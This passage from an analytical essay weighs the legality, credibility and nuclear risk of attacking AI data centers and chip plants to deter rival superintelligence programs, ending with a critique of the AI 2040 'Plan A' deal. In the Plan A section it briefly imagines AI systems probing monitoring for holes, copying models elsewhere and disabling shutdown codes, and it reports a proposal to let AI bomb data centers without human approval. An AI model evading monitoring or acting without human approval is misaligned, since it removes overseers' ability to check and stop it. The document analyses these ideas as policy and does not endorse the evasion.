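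Many lawyers accept such a claim when an attack is imminent. The traditional test, which dates from a dispute over an American steamer in the 1830s, requires a need to act so urgent that it leaves no time to deliberate. Some lawyers now use a looser test, under which the enemy must have clearly decided to attack and acting now must be the last chance to stop it.

A chip plant fits neither test, because its chips are still far from being a working AI system, and a government would then have to decide to use that system against the attacker. A data center that was finishing such a system would fit better, but the attacker would still need evidence that its rival had decided to attack, whereas the case for MAIM depends on what the rival would be able to do.

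The precedents mostly weigh against claiming self-defense for such an attack. The Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's 1981 bombing of an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor, which Israel had called self-defense. Many international lawyers also rejected the United States' claim that its June 2025 strikes on Iran were self-defense.

A government that feared losing control of AI would have an even stranger case, because nobody would be planning to attack it. It might plead necessity, which can excuse a state for breaking a rule to avert a grave and imminent peril. But necessity doesn't excuse breaking the most basic rules, and most lawyers count the ban on aggression among them. Anyone who believes that extinction is months away will probably see this as a flaw in the law rather than a reason to hold back. Members of a treaty like MIRI's could solve part of the problem by consenting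 to enforcement in advance, but their consent would not bind countries that never joined, and lawyers disagree about whether a member could later withdraw it.

The ban also covers threats. In 1996 the International Court of Justice said that threatening force is unlawful if using it in the same circumstances would be. A declared policy of bombing a rival's data centers could therefore break the law even if the threat worked and no bombing took place.

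### An operating training cluster

The law of armed conflict applies once a strike takes place, even if the countries were at peace until then. Iran started an armed conflict with the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain when its drones struck them, according to Klonowska and Schmitt.

An attacker may target only military objectives. A building qualifies if it makes "an effective contribution to military action" and if destroying it offers "a definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time. Both conditions come from a 1977 treaty, Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. China has joined the treaty and the United States has not, but both accept this definition. Whether a commercial building qualifies depends on its present or intended future use.

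A data center that runs intelligence analysis or military AI meets the test fairly easily. Training is harder to judge. Ioannis Kalpouzos, a visiting professor at Harvard Law School, told The Intercept (2026) that a site could become a target if it was currently training a language model that the military was using in operations. The outlet had asked him about an Amazon data center in Indiana whose chips helped build Anthropic's Claude model, which the American military reportedly used against Iran. Past training isn't enough, as Klonowska and Schmitt also conclude. A company's contract with the armed forces isn't enough either, because the building itself must be serving the military or be about to.

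Under these rules, a cluster that is updating a military model today is probably a lawful target, even if the model is mediocre, while one that trained the enemy's best military model last year and now trains a chatbot is probably a civilian object. The status of a cluster that a private company is using to try to build superintelligence is less clear, and depends on whether there is evidence that the armed forces will use the result. Where there is doubt, the prevailing view is that the attacker must treat the building as civilian. This standard is hard to meet because outsiders rarely know what a cluster is training.

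The attacker must also gain a *military* advantage. Schmitt writes in Just Security's *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target* that political, economic or psychological gains don't count, nor does pressuring the enemy to give up. Preserving the balance of power sounds more political than military. Casey Biggerstaff, who teaches law at West Point, is slightly more permissive in the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine’s Attacks on Oil Infrastructure and the “War-Sustaining” Debate* (2026). He writes that the advantage can be strategic or build up gradually, if the attacker's expectation of it is reasonable and not speculative. An attacker relying on a forecast of superintelligence would struggle to meet that condition.

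Lawyers disagree even about strikes that have already happened. Luke Moffet and Alannah Travers of Queen's University Belfast call Iran's attacks on Amazon likely war crimes (*AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, 2026). Vincent Boulanin, a researcher at a Stockholm peace institute, told Euronews (2026) that the target was very likely purely civilian and the attack therefore unlawful. Klonowska and Schmitt say the strikes were unlawful if the sites had no military use, but that there is too little public information to decide. ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) is similarly cautious. They disagree partly about how much to presume when neither side has published evidence.

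The Yandex strikes have divided opinion in the same way. Joseph Jarnecki of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, said they probably violated the law, according to Fakti's *Data Center Strikes*, which relays a Politico report. UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex data centers disrupt services in Russia* reports that Kubo Mačák, a specialist in the law of armed conflict, said storing military intelligence or powering military AI could make a data center a lawful target, but hosting bots or propaganda would not.

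### A plant that might supply a future program

An attacker that wanted to hit a chip plant because of future AI would have to rely on the plant's intended use. Schmitt says this requires evidence reliable enough for a reasonable commander to conclude that the enemy's military *will* use the object. Worst-case assumptions aren't enough, and neither is the mere possibility of converting the object to military use. He notes that without that limit, the number of lawful targets would be astronomical.

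Khachatryan's analysis of the Wildberries campaign shows how the standard would apply. A warehouse that passes drone parts to the army is a military objective, but one that stocks electronics for any customer is not, even if some customers turn out to be soldiers. Most AI chips resemble those electronics, since their makers sell them to companies that rent computing power to thousands of customers.

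Biggerstaff quotes a former Pentagon general counsel who said that each added link in the causal chain generally makes the military advantage less certain and more remote. This weakens the case for attacking a fab, which is at least four steps from a military AI system: packaging, installation, training and adoption by the armed forces.

An attacker might have a stronger legal argument if it cited a fab's military chips instead of AI. Some fabs also make chips for missiles, aircraft and radar, and a plant that regularly supplies weapons makers already contributes to military action. Ukraine's attacks on Kremniy El, the Russian military supplier, are much easier to defend on this ground than an attack on TSMC would be. The Public International Law & Policy Group (2025), an American legal nonprofit, makes a similar case for Ukraine's strikes on refineries and chemical plants. But the argument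 would work only in a war in which those weapons mattered, and a peacetime attacker would be starting that war itself.

The United States takes a wider view than most countries, treating an object as a possible target if it contributes to the enemy's "war-sustaining" capability, which can include industries that fund the war. Critics say this could make almost any business a target. The American view would not automatically make TSMC a target, since Washington also requires case-by-case evidence. But it would help anyone arguing for an attack on a chip company or a cloud provider, and the United States owns more of the world's cloud computing than any other country.

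An attacker also cannot declare a whole industry or company a military objective and must judge each building separately. A campaign against data centers would become harder to justify as the number of sites rises, because the attacker would need separate evidence for several dozen of them. A campaign against chip plants would involve fewer buildings, but the evidence for each would be weaker.

Attacking a training cluster that is doing military work is therefore easier to justify than attacking a fab that might supply a future cluster. If neither has a clear military use, both are civilian objects and an attacker may not strike either.

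### Harm that counts and harm that doesn't

Even when a target is lawful, the rule of proportionality prohibits an attack expected to cause civilian deaths, injuries or damage that would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The attacker must also take all feasible precautions to reduce that harm.

States and legal experts disagree about how the law protects the civilian part of a data center that also serves the military. The United States and Israel hold that once part of an indivisible building serves the military, the whole building is a target and an attacker need not separately weigh damage to it. The International Committee of the Red Cross holds that the attacker must still weigh damage to the civilian parts. Moffet and Travers go further and argue that attacking a shared site may be indiscriminate, and therefore unlawful, because a bomb cannot pick out individual servers.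 Schmitt says the entire site can become a target under the prevailing approach, but thinks an attacker who can hit only the military part must do so.

The proportionality rule leaves out most of the harm to everyone else. Klonowska and Schmitt say that mere inconvenience doesn't count, so an attacker could ignore people who cannot reach their bank accounts unless the failure led to something physical, such as severe hunger. Whether a loss of function counts by itself is unsettled. On their reading, most of the trillion dollars that the world might lose if it lost Taiwan's chips would not count either. A shortage of ventilators would count if the attacker could reasonably have foreseen that it would kill people. Schmitt says that attackers must consider foreseeable knock-on harm but admits that the outer limits of this duty are unclear, so it is uncertain whether the duty covers a chip shortage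 that kills patients on another continent a year later.

Workers count fully toward the civilian harm an attacker must weigh. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), raises the possibility that data center staff could lose their protection by taking a direct part in hostilities. Hickey and colleagues think an aggressive enemy might make this argument about engineers who refine AI models for picking military targets. It would be much harder to make about a technician in a chip factory, and the prevailing view is that even workers in a weapons factory remain civilians.

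The danger from a chip plant's chemicals also counts, but it does not give the plant special protection, which Additional Protocol I reserves for dams, dykes and nuclear power stations. The Lieber Institute's *Where the Environment Sits*, which discusses Russian refineries, argues that environmental damage belongs in the proportionality test but calls its place there fragile. The same reasoning would apply to a chemical release from a chip plant.

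The duty to take precautions favors milder methods. Klonowska and Schmitt write that if a cyber operation could cut off the military's access, an attacker following the Red Cross view should prefer it to bombing, which fits the lower rungs of the MAIM ladder. Schmitt adds that an attacker must consider other targets that would achieve the same effect at less risk to civilians. If a remote training site and a fab beside a city were both lawful targets and offered the same military gain, a state choosing between them would have to choose the training site. In practice, the state could argue that the gains differ because the two strikes would cause delays of different lengths at different times.

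Defenders also have duties. Klonowska and Schmitt (2026), in *Data Centers at War*, argue that peacetime decisions about where to put data centers and how to protect them may determine the risk to civilians in war. Moffet and Travers want governments to physically separate military from civilian computing, as they would keep a munitions factory out of a residential area. Governments could do this for new data centers at some cost, but it would be very hard for fabs, which make civilian and military chips on the same machines.

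### A neutral country that hosts the site

The law of neutrality protects the territory of countries that stay out of a war. An attacker may act there only if the enemy is using the territory for military operations and the neutral government cannot or will not stop it. Selling chips doesn't meet that condition. Under the Hague Convention of 1907, a neutral government need not prevent private exports to either side, even of weapons. South Korea could remain neutral while its companies sold memory to American companies during a war between the United States and China, and a Chinese strike on its plants would be an attack on South Korea.

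Data centers in neutral countries raise a harder problem, because an army can use them to fight a war elsewhere. UNIDIR warns that running military AI on foreign servers could draw attacks far from the fighting and widen the war. The 1907 convention lets neutral countries leave their telegraph and telephone cables open to both sides, and lawyers disagree about whether the same rule covers a rented data center that runs military AI. If it doesn't, the attacker should ask the host government to stop the use before resorting to force.

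An attacker also could not justify a strike on a neutral country's plant as a reprisal for its enemy's violation, because reprisals may be directed only at the state that committed it. Schmitt's example is that Iran could not attack a desalination plant in Kuwait in response to alleged American violations.

Taiwan's legal position is the most disputed. Beijing considers the island part of China and would deny that the UN Charter's ban on force between states applies to it. Many lawyers argue that the ban protects a territory that has governed itself for decades, whether or not other countries recognize it as a state. The rules on military objectives and proportionality would apply to an attack on Taiwan's chip plants under either view.

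## Which threat would a rival believe?

Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of sabotage will make sabotage unnecessary. This works only if the rival believes that the attacker can and will carry out the threat, and fears the loss enough to stop racing.

MIRI's critique of MAIM, which Hendrycks and Khoja attribute to David Abecassis, distinguishes two kinds of deterrence. Deterrence by denial persuades a rival that its project will fail, while deterrence by punishment persuades it that even success would leave it worse off. MAIM is supposed to work mainly by denial. But if attacks on compute only delay a determined program, as the strike simulation suggests, the rival can still expect to succeed later. Whether the threat deters the rival then depends on how much harm the attack would do.

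### Good evidence comes late

Nuclear deterrence has an unmistakable trigger, the launch of a missile, but Wildeford and Delaney argue that AI has no equivalent. A country can enlarge its training runs and automate its research a little at a time, and no single step seems to justify a war.

Hendrycks would draw the red line at fully automated AI research, which he calls an "intelligence recursion". MIRI doubts that outsiders could tell when it had begun, because AI tools already speed up human researchers and the speedup grows gradually. Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of attack to make rivals accept them. MIRI calls this reasoning circular, because a state needs the inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

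Abecassis fears the recursion could take days or weeks, while Hendrycks and Khoja expect months to years. Even at the slower pace, a government would have to notice the recursion, confirm it and agree on a response in time to attack the data centers.

MIRI's alternative, an earlier red line at chip fabrication, would give much more notice. But a chip plant is poor evidence of danger, because it may make phone processors one month and AI chips the next. China's SMIC already makes processors for AI chips, so a government that drew the line today would have to either attack existing plants at once or exempt them. An owner could also upgrade an old plant one machine at a time without ever clearly crossing the line.

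*Can the U.S. and China Deny AI* calls early strikes "optimal but inconvenient". Closing chip plants does the most good early, when the evidence of danger is weakest. Attacking data centers still works late, when the evidence is much better, but by then it gains only a little time.

Suppose a government threatened to attack chip plants as soon as it saw a 10 percent chance that a rival was about to dominate it. By its own estimate, it would be starting a war over a harmless program nine times out of ten. Its rival can work this out and will doubt the threat. If the government waited until it was 90 percent sure, the rival would have better reason to believe the threat, but by then the plants would have delivered most of the chips the program needed.

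In a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gave the end of 2028 as his median forecast for when AI research will be fully automated. If he is right, a government that wanted closed chip plants to have two years' effect before then would have to decide on roughly the evidence it has now.

### Do threats need exact lines?

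Hendrycks and Khoja think a vague threat can still deter. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has shut down the American power grid. Delaney similarly notes that it is unclear exactly what a Russian jet must do before a NATO country shoots it down, yet Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that nobody would shoot.

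In both examples, the forbidden act is plainly hostile and only the threshold is vague. Training a model is ordinary business, so a vague warning would leave a rival unsure whether the threat covered its project. Making chips looks even less like an attack, so vagueness probably weakens a threat against chip plants more than one against data centers.

Mild sabotage can also show a rival what the attacker won't tolerate, and Hendrycks and Khoja see early escalation as a way to send a message when talks have failed. But the mildest step against a chip supply is an export control. The United States has used those against China for years and for several reasons, so Beijing would be unlikely to see another one as a threat to its plants. Interference with a training run is a clearer signal if the victim notices it and doesn't blame a software fault.

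### What a racer stands to lose

In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), written for the American research institute RAND, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr doubt that even a credible threat would stop a rival. They write, in a passage quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja, that halting would bring "essentially the same costs as being the victim of a MAIM attack", because the state loses its program either way. If so, the state may as well race and hope that nobody attacks.

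A company that stops trying to build superintelligence can keep its data centers and sell AI services from them, while a company whose data centers are bombed loses both the buildings and the income. But this difference is small compared with what a state could gain from superintelligence. Abecassis argues that a state that expects either to dominate the world or to be dominated won't give up just because an attack might set it back.

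Losing chip plants would damage the wider economy, so the victim would lose far more than an AI program. By the logic of Rehman and his colleagues, this makes a threat to the plants the stronger deterrent. But the threat is harder to believe, because the attacker would usually share the loss.

Hendrycks and Khoja say a threat can be useful without stopping the race. A racer that expects sabotage has to pay for protection, and it may avoid the riskiest methods if the threat applies only to those. This argument is stronger for data centers than for chip plants, because a country worried about its chip plants will build more of them in safer places, and more plants eventually mean more chips.

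Psychology could lead a rival's leaders either to heed a threat or to ignore it. MIRI notes that leaders often avoid risks, even when the odds favor taking them, and might be unwilling to bet a huge investment on nobody attacking. But fear of losing the race could make them reckless, and a government that relies on private AI companies might hesitate to restrain them because doing so could forfeit its only chance of winning.

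### Would the attacker go through with it?

People now regard training an AI model as normal and firing missiles at a data center as unacceptable. Wildeford and Delaney point out that MAIM can work only if this changes enough for a government to treat a giant training run as an act of war. Hendrycks and Khoja expect it to change, since mutual assured destruction would also have sounded absurd in 1930.

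In September 2026, CNAS published a report suggesting military strikes on Chinese data centers to keep China from reaching artificial general intelligence first, according to OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents. Critics widely called the proposal reckless, according to the same entry. Defenders of MAIM also focus on data centers. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, an online essay, predicts that rivals would sabotage an American "AI Manhattan Project" because its data centers would be easy to find and target. Far fewer people advocate strikes on chip plants to slow AI.

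According to the simulation, three things would have to be true before China struck American AI infrastructure. Beijing would have to know that the United States was on the verge of superintelligence, believe that Washington would use it to overpower China, and judge the likely retaliation worth accepting. Beijing could hardly know the first years in advance, so that condition favors a threat against data centers. The third condition favors a small attack, which China could present as limited and combine with an offer to negotiate. But an attack on dozens of data centers would not look limited, nor would one on chip plants in third countries.

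In assessing the case for MAIM, Delaney gives a 70 percent chance that China will expect a lone American superintelligence to strip it of nearly all its power. If it does, he gives a 60 percent chance that China will take action that delays American AI by at least six months, and after that a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down. Together, these estimates imply about a 25 percent chance that all three happen.

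These are only Delaney's guesses, as he makes clear, but his six-month condition is useful for comparing the two targets. If the simulation's figures are right, an attack on the largest data centers alone would barely meet it, and a late one might not. Closing chip plants early would meet it easily. Delaney considers actions ranging from cyberattacks to the use of nuclear weapons, but not an attack on chip plants, which by these figures is the action most likely to cause the delay he describes.

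The United States might also doubt China's threats. Delaney notes that Beijing has issued many "final warnings" with little result. Hendrycks and Khoja think powerful states could block the chip supply for months or years. Doing so would show that China was serious without destroying anything. But if the United States expected the supply to resume in less than nine months, when the two losses become equal, it would fear an attack on its data centers more.

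### The risk of nuclear war

An attack on data centers would usually hit the territory of a nuclear power. Delaney notes that no two nuclear-armed rivals have yet fought a major direct war. Wildeford and Delaney add that the 2018 US nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so even sabotage without missiles carries some nuclear risk. Missile strikes on dozens of sites would look much worse, because an early-warning officer could not tell that the incoming missiles were meant only for computers.

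The victim might also believe its AI program was months from a decisive advantage, and could then strike back hard to protect what was left, or rush to finish and use an untested system. Late attacks on data centers would happen when both governments were most frightened and had the least time to talk.

Attacking chip plants in Taiwan or South Korea looks like a safer first step for China because neither has nuclear weapons. But the United States has a defense treaty with South Korea and keeps troops there. It deliberately leaves open whether it would fight for Taiwan, and an attack on Taiwan's plants would look like the start of an invasion. Washington might then prepare for a war over the island while Beijing believed it had made only a limited attack on the chip industry.

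American attacks on China's AI program would lack even that apparent safety, because SMIC's fabs and China's data centers are both on Chinese soil. The only advantage of attacking the fabs is that there may be fewer of them, and an attack on fewer targets is easier to mistake for a limited one, or to defend as one. China has long promised never to use nuclear weapons first, but no one knows if it would keep that promise after an attack on its mainland.

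The simulation's author argues that a state that has already decided to hit data centers on a rival's mainland adds little risk by hitting the supply chain too. That is reasonable for an American attack on China, where both kinds of target are in one country, but much less convincing for a Chinese attack on the United States, because hitting the supply chain would bring in Taiwan and probably South Korea.

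Attacks on data centers must also be repeated to delay a program for long, and each one is another chance for a mistake. One attack might be enough for a chip plant that takes years to rebuild, but the victim would then have years to retaliate while its economy suffered. Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers and chip plants have not led to nuclear war, but the two countries had already been fighting for years, and only Russia has nuclear weapons.

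A third country could also get involved. The simulation's author imagines a nuclear power with no AI industry of its own threatening both the United States and China to gain time. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a state such as Russia might prefer a preventive war if it lost hope of sabotaging its rivals or stealing their models. They use this to argue for MAIM because they think the danger comes from the race and would exist without any deterrence policy. They have a point, but it doesn't make either kind of attack easier to control once it has begun.

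### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in 2026, tries to make destruction both credible and less dangerous. In its scenario, called Plan A, the United States and China agree to slow down, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The group describes Plan A as a recommendation, not a prediction.

The two countries do not trust each other, so they need a deal that neither can cheat on. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains that they would jointly control the supply of new chips, locate existing ones, and put all of them in data centers that both sides can audit.

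Plan A lets the world keep building chips while holding back automated AI research. Kokotajlo, who led the project, warned on 80,000 Hours that if the deal collapsed after several years, everybody would start racing again with far more compute than before. His safeguard is mutually assured compute destruction, in which each side can destroy the data centers the other has built since the deal. The older ones would survive, leaving both countries with roughly the compute they had when the deal began.

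Kokotajlo suggests two ways to do this and would use both. The chips could be designed to stop working unless they regularly received a code from the rival government. And the United States could build its new data centers in Mongolia, while China built its in Canada, or in any other country willing to host them. If the deal broke down, each side could seize the other's sites without firing at home territory. He expects the staff to wreck the chips before they let an enemy take them. He hopes this would be an "off-ramp from World War III".

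This would remove some of the worst features of a strike, because the two sides would have accepted the arrangement in advance and no missile would land near Washington or Beijing. But Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that the plan treats Mongolia and Canada as convenient locations rather than as countries with their own interests. Kokotajlo answers that several countries would want the money and the influence, though he expects hard bargaining over who gets the power to destroy what.

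### Would anybody push the button?

*Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, by the research group Forethought, raises three objections. The "dry tinder" is the compute that accumulates while the deal holds. On Forethought's reading of Plan A, the world would have about 100 times as much compute in 2033 as in 2030, and about 100 times more again by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that every tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. At that rate, an explosion that would take a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

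At that speed, a government might not detect cheating soon enough. A cheater could use millions of AI systems to look for holes in the monitoring and copy its best models elsewhere before anyone reacted. Kokotajlo's main protection is to publish what happens in research data centers in real time, so that rival companies, foreign governments and the public can watch. That should catch open cheating quickly, but it would fail if the cheater successfully attacked the monitoring itself.

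Even after detecting a violation, the rival would have to destroy the compute within days. Forethought warns that the cheater might have disabled the shutdown codes and sent troops to defend the sites. A third AI power would make this harder. If Europe caught up and put some of its data centers within China's reach and some within America's, neither country alone could destroy all of them. China and Europe could then cheat together, and the United States could not stop them.

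Forethought worries most that the rival might not choose to destroy the compute. Under nuclear deterrence, neither side attacks because it expects the other to hit back. Under Plan A, the same fear of retaliation would discourage the rival from punishing a cheater. If the United States broke the deal, China could destroy the American data centers and lose its own, or it could keep them and join the race. Destroying the data centers would not help China win, either. Forethought estimates that in 2040 China would have more than half as much compute as the United States, but only a tenth as much if both sides destroyed what they had built since the deal.

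Destroying data centers would also not be enough, because the cheater's chip plants could replace the lost chips and its robots could build more plants. Forethought gives the AI Futures Project's growth rate for 2030 to 2033 as roughly fivefold a year, and at that pace the plants would replace the lost chips in about five months. At the slower growth of the late 2030s, they would need one to three years, although a country that had left the deal might build faster. Plan A therefore also confines each side's chip plants and robots to special zones that the other can easily destroy.

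Including the plants among the targets makes the attack work, but also makes the threat harder to believe. By then the plants and robots would be most of the physical economy, and both sides would lose theirs if the threat were carried out. Forethought mentions that Nvidia's lobbying was enough to get American export controls on its chips removed, and expects far greater pressure against destroying whole industries. A new president might also fear AI less than the one who signed the deal.

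Kokotajlo agrees that the cost is enormous and says it should be. He argues that a high cost would keep countries from destroying a rival's compute over a tariff, and that they would do it only to stop something they feared even more. They would handle milder disputes through ordinary diplomacy. He also concedes that the threat could fail. An American president might announce that superintelligence had become safe, and other countries might half believe it and be "too chicken" to blow up the data centers. He still thinks the world would be better off than in an unrestricted race, because it would have had several years to study the problem.

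His answer deals with deliberate threats better than with mistakes. Friedman argues that vulnerable sites can invite an early attack, because a government that expects to lose its compute may use it or seize the other side's first. *To MAIM or Not to MAIM*, another online essay, similarly says that the AI race in general increases the incentive to strike a competitor's infrastructure first. Forethought suggests removing the hesitation by letting very reliable AI systems bomb data centers when they detect a violation, without human approval. That would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could then destroy much of the economy before anyone checks it.

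*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticizes Plan A for describing the standoff in detail but barely covering how the two governments would make decisions together. This omission also matters for credibility, because a threat this costly is most believable when both sides know exactly which act would trigger it.

Forethought leans toward another plan, which would ban new data centers and chip plants and let AI improve slowly through better software. If that deal broke down, competitors would have to build the extra compute before they could use it. Kokotajlo calls this a "very reasonable alternative", but he points out that nobody can uninvent an algorithm, and that extra compute can allow for safer but less efficient kinds of AI. Under the software plan, governments would not need to threaten to destroy huge new chip industries, because the deal would have kept anyone from building them.
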